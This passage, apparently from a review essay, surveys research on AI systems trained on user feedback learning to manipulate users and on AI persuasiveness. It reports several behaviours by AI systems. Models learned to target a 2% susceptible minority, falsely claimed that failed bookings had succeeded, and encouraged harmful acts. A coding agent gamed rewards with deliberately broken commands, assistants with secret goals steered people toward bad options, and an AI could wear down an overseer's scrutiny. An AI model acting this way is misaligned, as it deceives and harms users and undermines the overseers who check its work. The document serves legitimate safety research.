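The researchers then trained groups of agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best, a technique called population-based training. Many of these agents learned to cooperate. Each was still learning from the current round alone, but cooperators ended up with higher scores and so survived the selection. With some settings this happened even when selection came after every round. The likely reason is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so starts from a better position. Even without selection, training agents only on the current round did not reliably make them short-sighted. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, led to cooperation in three runs out of five.

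Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site where every top article raised interest in its topic and readers who disliked it came back less often. Selecting among recommenders produced accurate predictions sooner than training without selection, but it also changed the readers' interests and the make-up of the audience more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weak systems may look safer than their successors will be. To prevent it, the researchers moved each learner between copies of its environment so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the game but not on the news site.

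In all these simulations, the researchers decided in advance how readers would respond. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) summarises another example, an experiment by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple recommender learned to polarise its users, given the assumption that exposure to opposing views can make people more extreme. These experiments show what training will find if people are easy to influence, but not how easy people are to influence.

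### A reward that depends on who the person has become

The usual mathematical model of a system that learns from rewards, the *Markov decision process*, cannot represent this problem because its reward function never changes. At each step, the world is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with some probability. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ scores the step, and the system's task is to maximise its total reward over $H$ steps.

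Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single $R$ with a family of functions $R_\theta$. The new symbol $\theta$ stands for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges. The system's actions can change it along with the world:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

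Two people, or one person before and after a change in preferences, can now give the same event different scores. The Princeton group's hindsight training corrected a customer's expectations but assumed that her preferences stayed fixed. Here preferences can change, so someone has to decide which $\theta$ to use for scoring. Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous* if no way of acting is best under every $\theta$ the person might reach.

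Suppose a news app can show a user either a balanced feed or an outrage feed each day for ten days. At first she gives the balanced feed 5 points a day and the outrage feed 2. One day of the outrage feed changes her preferences, and from then on she gives the balanced feed 1 point a day and the outrage feed 9.

| Who does the scoring | Ten days of outrage | Ten days of balance |
|---|---|---|
| The user as she is on each day | 83 | 50 |
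| Her original self | 20 | 50 |
| Her altered self | 90 | 10 |

The 83 is 2 points from the first day, when she still dislikes outrage, plus 9 points from each of the other nine. A system trained to maximise her daily ratings over the ten days will therefore choose outrage. Someone who checks on day ten will find her satisfied, although on day one she would have refused the change in her tastes.

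Neither self is a neutral judge, since each prefers the feed that suits her. A third party might average their views. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, for example, has argued that a person whose values change should give weight to past, present and future selves. But the result then depends on the weights. In this example, balance wins only if the original self gets more than 73% of the weight. It is also unclear whether a 9 from one self means as much satisfaction as a 9 from the other.

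The numbers also aren't enough to tell whether the change was for the worse. Suppose someone is choosing between running and staying on the sofa. At first she gives running 2 and the sofa 5, but after her first run she gives them 9 and 1. The totals are the same as in the earlier example, yet most people would now side with her changed preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look welcome. Telling harmful influence from welcome influence therefore requires a definition of manipulation.

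### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise, most of which match something developers or philosophers have proposed. The table applies them to the feed, assuming that the user would not change without the app.

| Whose scores count | Choice of feed | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment (real-time reward) | Outrage | It pays to change her into someone easier to please |
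| The person at the end (final reward) | Outrage | Her earlier selves have no say |
| The person at the start (initial reward) | Balance | It can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| The selves she would have had without the system | Balance | It gives up on helping her change for the better |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development as it would have been | Balance | It may allow little beyond doing nothing |
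| The person now, one step at a time (myopic reward) | Balance | It still permits harmful influence that pleases at once |
| One self chosen in advance as the right one | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| Every self, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Depends on the alternative | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last definition is the most cautious. If several ways of acting pass its test, it keeps those that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off. If the alternative to the app is no feed, which both selves score at 0, ten days of outrage earn 20 from one self and 90 from the other. Outrage therefore passes the test despite its unwanted influence, and so does balance. If the user already has a balanced feed, every day of outrage lowers her original self's score by 3 points, so the system may only leave her feed alone.

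An AI scored by a person's initial self can still have a reason to change her. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his present ambition will push him to become someone who is miserable by his later standards.

The length of time over which the system collects reward matters too. If the app's system counts only one day, balance earns a higher rating than outrage, 5 to 2. Over two days, outrage earns more, 11 to 10. Carroll's group prove a general version for a person who can change once and can't change back. If the altered person gives higher ratings in the long run than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will maximise its reward by altering her.

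Shortening the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem, though. Clickbait pleases people immediately but reduces their trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has reason to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Short planning also fails whenever the person scores the system after it has already influenced her. Judged by her final self, outrage wins even on a single day, 9 to 5. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF resembles this case most closely, because evaluators judge a reply after reading it.

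The analysis assumes that the developer knows every self's scores and how each action changes them. No developer knows this, so the problem is even harder in practice. The analysis also needs a definition of what would have happened without the system, which is difficult to give for something people use all day. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without any theory of which self to serve.

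### A model that learned whom to mislead

Theory shows that the incentive exists, but not whether a language model would act on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small safety-trained model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round the model talked to simulated users, another language model rated the conversations as those users might, and an algorithm made well-rated behaviour more likely. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in four settings:

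- *Therapy.* The user wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The model learned to encourage it.
- *Booking.* The user asked for a flight or similar, but the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether a trip was such a good idea in this weather.
- *Advice.* The user was wavering over a harmful act such as trying cigarettes. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
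- *Politics.* The model learned to agree strongly with the user's opinion, however extreme.

The model behaved almost entirely well at the start, except in some of the advice cases. Its behaviour changed within a few rounds of training.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for praising their drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with users of whom only some would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% would, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else proper advice. The background descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't depend on that hint.

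A small minority is enough if the model can tell its members from other users. Encouraging everybody would lose the approval of 98 users in 100 to gain that of two, but encouraging only those two gains their approval and loses none. Making the minority smaller therefore weakens the incentive without reversing it. Using paid raters is safer in this respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge it.

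The obvious safeguards didn't reliably work. Mixing standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly in the therapy setting. Using a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of this filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the borderline ones that got through.

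Standard tests did little to reveal the problem. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't change at all, because the benchmarks contain no such users. The extra safety examples improved the scores, but the behaviour in therapy conversations remained. An AI judge that read conversations like those used in training could spot the blatant cases but often missed the subtle ones, and only the developer has such conversations.

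When the models wrote out their reasoning before replying, they almost always justified the harmful answer as good for the user, and sometimes proposed deceiving her for her own benefit. This fits the idea that training can select manipulative behaviour even when the model has no plan to do harm, though written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what produces an answer.

The experiment has serious limits. The users were simulated, and the models are now old. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, developed the same behaviours, but they too date from 2024. A more important limit here is that the trained models mostly exploited weaknesses the simulated users already had, so Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming* and reserve *tampering* for deeper and more lasting changes to what people want. The advice setting came closest to such a change,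 because users who took the harmful step then had a good experience and rated later messages more highly, but the researchers call that set-up unrealistic. The experiment showed that a model can learn through training to find people whose approval is easy to win, but it didn't establish whether a model can make more people like them.

### Later evidence, for and against

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers. Misleading or otherwise harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original models. Some increases were small in absolute terms. For example, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% of one model's sales pitches. The share of that model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, but the other model's share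 fell. Real people compared 925 pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained model's 56% of the time, so approval from simulated customers carried over to real people to some extent.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that 1,500 people had given in 2023, then brought back 530 of them two years later for a blind comparison. The participants preferred the trained versions. On a ten-point scale, an AI grader scored those versions 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for seeking a personal relationship. Participants rewarded both traits even after the researchers adjusted for reply length.

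The effect is in the same direction as in the simulations but much milder. The difference may come from the method, because Kirk's group used direct preference optimisation, which also did less damage than reinforcement learning in the Princeton group's shop. Kirk's group also found that simulated users flattered the model far more than real users did (3.4 against 1.2 on the ten-point scale). With real users, flattery by either side made flattery by the other slightly more likely in the next turn, whereas more flattery from simulated users led to less from the model. Simulations may therefore misrepresent the feedback between person and system that matters here. Neither Kirk's group nor El and Zou tested whether a model singles out a susceptible minority.

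The best counterargument comes from Cursor, which trains its coding assistant Composer on live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. The model found loopholes. It issued deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers had been discarding those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both and changed the rewards. Its researchers argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, who are trying to get things done, and that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report".

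That argument is convincing for code, because a programmer usually finds out when an edit doesn't work and removes it, and Cursor measures whether edits stay. But the argument depends on a user who still objects. The user of the outrage feed wouldn't complain, because by the second day she likes what she is getting.

### Does training on one conversation remove the problem?

Developers mostly reward language models for a single reply or a single conversation. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) criticises existing methods for considering only immediate preferences and ignoring how those preferences may deteriorate. But this short horizon also supports an objection to much of the worry that AI systems will change their users. If training gives a system no credit for next month's approval, it doesn't reward the system for changing users this month to win that approval. A news app optimised for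 one day at a time would show the balanced feed every day, and the user would never change.

The objection is right about the most dramatic scenario, since none of these experiments shows a language model learning to shape a person over weeks to gain their approval later. Williams and colleagues rewarded conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but they blame unstable training and expect harm to increase with better methods.

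It is much weaker against influence within one conversation, where the user rates the reply after it has affected her. Training on the conversation alone was also enough to produce the lies and encouragement in Williams's experiment.

Selecting between models can also introduce a longer horizon. A company that tries several versions of a model for weeks and keeps the one people use most is doing roughly what population-based training did in the cooperation game. OpenAI looked at usage patterns as well as ratings in its trials before the GPT-4o update. A company makes few such choices compared with a simulation, so the selection pressure is probably far weaker, but a short-sighted reward doesn't prevent it because it comes from outside training.

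Removing the incentive to change people also doesn't give the system a reason to leave them as they are. Anderson and colleagues describe a widely reported case in which a speculative late-night chat grew, over days, into a story that took over the user's life. The assistant kept reinforcing a sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating got worse. Training that favours agreeable next replies is enough to explain this, even if the system is never rewarded for what the user would think at the end of the week.

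Fixing short-sighted training can create another problem. *Long-term Measurements* proposes turning measurements of users over time into training signals, and OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But the objection was plausible because the system lacked a long horizon, and training on the user's own long-term satisfaction supplies one. The news app chooses balance when scored by the day and outrage when scored over ten days. A long-term measure avoids this only if the system can't improve its score by changing what the user likes. Measuring whether she is losing skills, which *Long-term Measurements* also proposes, is a better candidate than measuring whether she is happy with the app.

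### What memory and long sessions change

Memory lets the effects of one conversation carry over into the next, whether or not training rewards this. It also gives the model the kind of personal clues that Williams's model used to identify susceptible users. *PersistBench* (2026) compared five models with and without access to stored memories on 200 test cases. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy, though the models still failed about 30% of the cases without them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement with the user, but found no such increase for Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it builds profiles poorly.

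Over a long exchange, an assistant can also shift towards what the user wants at that moment. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models facing ten rounds of objections increasingly favoured the user's immediate preference over the long-term goal the user had originally set.

Other tests found the opposite mistake. *HorizonBench* (2026) gave 25 leading models months of simulated conversation in which a life event had changed what the user wanted. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than random errors would explain. The models recalled the user's earlier statements but failed to infer her new preference from the event.

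An assistant with an outdated picture of someone could also hold her back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with three quantities: the user's values $V$, the assistant's picture of them $M$, and the values $E$ that suit her circumstances. Leaving out friends and chance, each step changes them as follows:

$$M \leftarrow M + \lambda (V - M) \qquad\qquad V \leftarrow V + w(E - V) + \alpha (M - V)$$

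The assistant updates its picture at rate $\lambda$, the user learns from the world at rate $w$, and the assistant's influence pulls her towards its picture of her with strength $\alpha$. If circumstances change at a steady speed $v$, her values settle into trailing behind them by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, she lags three times as far behind as without the assistant. If the assistant updates ten times faster, she lags only 20% further behind than without it. An assistant can therefore hold someone to her old values even while trying to serve her faithfully. The model assumes that assistants pull people this way, so it gives no evidence of how strong the pull is in practice.

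Repeated contact with an AI may change people more than personalisation does. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how people dealt with the models came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised. Personalisation did affect people's attitudes and behaviour in seeking advice and sharing information. Five days is too short to show a change in people's values.

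Researchers have also begun to train assistants across many sessions. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) rewards an agent for accurate notes on what a simulated user prefers, and *PEARL* (2026) rewards a calendar assistant for giving a high rank to the event the user accepted. Both goals are sensible, and rewarding accurate notes is different from rewarding approval. But the calendar reward resembles the click predictor's score, because a user with more regular habits is easier to predict. If a developer ran such training for months on real people, the assistant could improve its score by making their habits more regular.

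Longer tasks have advantages too. Cursor's users now react within about an hour of a suggested edit, and the company expects future agents to work for several hours before anyone checks the result. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge finished work. That should help with flaws that only show at the end. It should help less with the agent's influence on the user, because by then the agent will have made more of the choices that determine what the user sees and has come to expect.

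So far there is little sign that such systems have changed what people want from AI. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the statements they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% said these still reflected their preferences, although the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. This evidence is limited, because people tend to agree with their own earlier words, 47% edited their statement, and views about AI are only a small part of anyone's values. The wish for personalised guidance was the only type that became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

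## How strongly AI systems influence people

Whether training teaches an AI system to change people depends partly on how easily people change. Most experiments test this by asking people the same question before and after they talk to a chatbot for ten or fifteen minutes, but they differ in what they measure. A woman deciding how to invest her savings might come to agree that growth funds are a sensible investment, which is a change in *attitude*. She might buy one, which is a change in *behaviour*. Or she might start to care more about quick gains than about security, which is a change in *values* and would affect decisions unrelated to the fund. Researchers have plenty of evidence on attitudes, less on behaviour and almost none on values.

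### Changing opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human persuaders. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced AI), ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and rated it again. Participants weren't told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

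The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue by supplying information. To find people who could beat them, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept the best. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

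| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted people's views by about 13 points. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. None of the 275 people whom the researchers assessed individually in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI.

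The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance. The last row of the table compares them with the AI in the same experiment. Measured the same way, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points, so it narrowed but did not close.

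The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The researchers think speed helps the AI persuade people because it leaves time for more claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The restriction changed length, speed and claims together, and the researchers' figures imply that the coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI with fewer than five claims per conversation.

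Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned a lot. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up". An evaluator who rewards replies for seeming informative may therefore reward invented facts too, as readers did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues when they accepted made-up statistics.

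These models had instructions to persuade, but a model can also move opinions without being told to. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people, most of whom spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some versions of the model had a side to defend, but even the one without a side moved people towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough. Nobody had chosen that direction, which presumably came from the model's training.

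Most of the change in opinion fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the AI's effect lasted, so the participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that spoke to voters in spring would have little of its gain left by winter.

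### Changing decisions

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg's group, each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £824,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased giving by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and could no longer detect either effect. People readily give away a pound they have just received, so the result is weak evidence about large donations or votes.

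*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) studied AI assistants that tried to harm the people they advised. The 233 participants worked through imaginary situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or coping with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three bad ones. The bad trackers included one that probably didn't exist and one with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

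One group of participants had a neutral assistant. A second group's assistant had a secret goal of getting the user to prefer a particular bad option, which would earn it 100 points. A third group's assistant had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and could see the participant's personality test scores.

In the emotional situations, people moved to a harmful option in 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant and in 13% with the neutral one. In the financial situations, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants, compared with 28% for the neutral assistant according to the body of the paper, or 36% according to its abstract. An ordinary model given only a goal got about as many people to switch as one also given the list of tactics.

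Participants mostly liked these assistants. In the emotional situations, 86% found the assistant with only a secret goal helpful and 87% found the neutral one helpful, so a developer who relied on that rating couldn't have told them apart. In the financial situations, the ratings differed, at 87% for the assistant with only a secret goal and 97.5% for the neutral one, and some participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. 13% did so for the assistant with only a goal, and 29% for the one with tactics.

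The study measures what a model can do when instructed to manipulate people, but it provides little evidence of how often models do so unprompted. Its participants also chose on behalf of an imaginary person and had nothing at stake, whereas people spending their own money might check whether the tracker existed.

### Flattery and other people

An assistant that always sides with the user can affect how the user treats other people, even though it has no hidden goal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often assistants take the user's side. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models said the writer was not at fault in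 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a quarrel, imagined themselves as the person at fault and read an AI's reply. In the other, they recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. In each experiment, the AI took the participant's side for half of the people and didn't for the rest.

On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering assistant rated themselves more in the right, by about 2 points for the imaginary quarrel and 1 point for their own. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. Yet they rated the flattering assistant's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects remained after adjustment for personality, attitudes to AI and other traits, so they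 don't seem to be confined to gullible users.

One likely reason is that the flattering assistant mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The user may hear nothing false, but she misses information that might have changed her mind. The argument about the fund similarly left out its worst year.

The experiments compared a flattering assistant with one that disagreed, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. They also measured what people intended to do, and someone who says she won't apologise may still apologise the next morning, after she has calmed down.

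Flattery may work differently on political opinions. In the conversations about feminism, Frantzi and colleagues found no link between flattery and changes of opinion, though flattery did affect how people experienced the conversation. But GPT-4o flattered nearly everyone, leaving few unflattered people for comparison. The two results are compatible if flattery mainly strengthens what people already think of themselves, while arguments lead them to new views. Raters would like the flattering assistant in both cases, and their ratings wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of influence.

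### Ordinary conversations

Laboratory studies can't show how often an assistant leads people astray when nobody has set it up to do so. Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one ordinary week in December 2025.

The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Losing a skill or deferring to somebody else doesn't count by itself. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she owns a GPS receiver is no worse at seeing the world accurately or acting on her values.

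A transcript rarely reveals what the user's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 graded conversations from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- *Reality distortion* is severe when the AI confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.
- *Value judgement distortion* is severe when the user systematically hands her moral judgement over to the AI.
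- *Action distortion* is severe when she leaves many decisions to it across different parts of her life.

On a test set, more than 95% of Claude's grades were within one level of a human's, which is accurate enough for rough estimates but not for precise rates.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Each of the other two occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

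They also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found evidence of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or unwanted actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because they count only people who showed these signs in the same conversation. Most users in the first group showed no regret and kept their beliefs. They had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed.

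### Why the ratings matter for training

The higher ratings that users gave to conversations with moderate or severe potential are more worrying once we separate the harms users noticed from those they didn't. In a further sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those where the user had visibly adopted a false belief received more thumbs-ups than average. Conversations with signs of distorted value judgements or actions, where users often expressed regret, received far fewer.

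A thumbs-up is therefore a reasonable signal about mistakes that users discover before they rate, but it is misleading about other mistakes. A model trained on these ratings would learn to avoid writing messages that people regret at once, but also to confirm people's suspicions about their neighbours. OpenAI had to withdraw its GPT-4o update after adding this kind of signal to its training.

Conversations in which an AI could distort a user's thinking are rare, but that is little protection. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to single out 2% of its users. The users most at risk are often easy to recognise. About one in 300 conversations with Claude showed severe signs of vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the more vulnerable the user, the more often Claude's replies had the potential to distort their thinking. A model could learn from ratings to reassure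 these people without changing how it answers anyone else.

The direct evidence on training is milder. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and let one of Anthropic's reward models pick the best. This selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so the reward model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged them. It had been trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers rather than answers that users gave a thumbs-up, which may explain the milder result.

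The ratings are also a crude measure, because each one applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply.

### Changes in values

None of these experiments measured a lasting change in values. Hackenburg's participants changed their minds about policies, but learning a new fact can do that without changing what someone cares about. Cheng's participants became less willing to apologise after one quarrel, which doesn't show that they now valued friendship less. Sabour's participants made choices on behalf of somebody else, so those choices don't necessarily reflect their own values.

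*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, an effect that was still present two months later. This change in belief doesn't necessarily reflect a change in values, since a person may give up a conspiracy theory because she still values the truth.

Sharma and colleagues found no cases of visibly distorted value judgements among users in the December conversations, although they found some in the rated sample. They warn against reading much into the absence of cases in December, because their method depends on users recognising the harm and mentioning it, and someone who now judges by her changed values would rarely do either.

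The longer studies, a five-day one by Google DeepMind and a two-year one by Kirk and colleagues, provide only tentative evidence. The second had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI.

A proper test of whether AI systems change people's values would randomly assign people to use an assistant or not for many months, then look at their choices in areas they had never discussed with it. If people who had talked to an assistant only about money became less patient with their children, that would be better evidence of changed values than shifts in how they rate policies. Such an experiment would be expensive, and it gets harder to run as more people use AI. Until somebody runs one, claims that AI systems do or don't reshape what people value rest on theory, simulations and individual cases.

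### Why persuasion in the laboratory may not travel

Some writers doubt that even the experiments on attitudes and behaviour reveal much about the world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AIs beat expert humans in studies. But he argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can now buy superhuman persuasion, we should see it working, and he finds no evidence that it does. His explanation, from the subtitle on his blog, is that AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen.

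Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a settled view harder still. Experiments avoid the problem of getting attention by paying people to talk. He reports one estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, winning over a voter costs $48–75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning, which is a useful saving but not a transformative one.

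Simon also warns against confusing persuasion with manipulation, and much of the experimental evidence concerns models that argued with facts. In an earlier British study with more than 42,000 participants, models were more persuasive when they put more information in their replies, while tailoring arguments to the individual did little. This gives less reason for the popular fear that an AI will find each person's secret weakness. But Hackenburg's participants couldn't tell the true facts from the false ones, so the finding is less reassuring about whether models persuade honestly.

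Linch, writing for the research group Forethought, puts current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional in persuasion, in a broad sense that includes building relationships and attracting attention. He gives more weight to how little influence he sees AI having in the world than to experiments. But he describes one experiment that suggests stronger influence, in which researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o argue with users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. It did better than about 98% of human participants, whereas in OpenAI's test on similar material it had reached only about the 78th percentile. In the covert experiment it also lied freely, at one point posing as a trauma counsellor, which an ethics committee would not allow in a laboratory study.

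The two sides are more compatible than they seem. People on ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. This supports Tadepalli's and Simon's view that attention is the scarce resource. It also suggests that experiments may understate how much an AI can influence someone who is already listening.

### The overseer who is already listening

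Hackenburg et al. note that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid study. This difficulty doesn't protect overseers, because their job is to read what the system writes, often for hours a day.

An overseer's settled views protect her somewhat. She probably has firm opinions on whether the company should deceive its customers, and an AI would struggle to change them. But she usually has no opinion on whether a particular database change is safe until she reads the AI's description of it, so the AI can shape her view without having to overturn an existing one. Expertise offers only limited protection. In Hackenburg's data, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

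Fading is a comfort in politics, where months may pass between the conversation and the vote. An overseer often approves an action within a minute of reading the argument for it, when the effect is at its strongest. She will also be back the next day. Suppose that each day's work moves her 0.1 points towards trusting the system, and that shifts fade at a constant rate that leaves 14% after 300 days, roughly the share that survived in Hackenburg's follow-up. The rate is then about 0.65% a day, and her trust will level off at

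$$\frac{0.1}{0.0065} \approx 15 \text{ points}$$

above where it began, more than the AI achieved in a single conversation. The crucial assumption is that the daily pushes add up. If hearing the same sort of argument for the hundredth time does nothing, the total will be far smaller. Hackenburg's group lists the question as one for future research.

An overseer who works with a system every day also sees it make mistakes, which gives her a defence that strangers lack. If she has caught it inventing a test result, she will read its next report more carefully. Li and colleagues point out that repetition can make an answer seem more credible and a request more persuasive, but that a later exchange can also correct an earlier error. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the overseer discovers the errors. If a system is right the 99 times she can check its work, she will come to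 trust it even if it is wrong the one time she can't.

A stronger reason for calm is that the systems in the main experiments had instructions to persuade people, while a coding agent normally has instructions to fix code. This difference also applies to the agent's overseer, and it probably explains much of why everyday use looks so much less alarming than the laboratory results. But it would disappear if training on the overseer's approvals gave the agent an incentive to be convincing. Sabour's assistants did not need to be taught how to manipulate people once they had an incentive to do it.

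Finally, much of what an overseer judges has a right answer. She can run the agent's code to see whether it works, but there is no such test for whether a policy proposal is good. These checks protect her only if she does them herself. If she only has time to read the agent's summary, she is in much the same position as Hackenburg's participants, who read 294 fluent words at a time and couldn't tell which claims were false.

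## Whether a human in the loop makes an AI system safe

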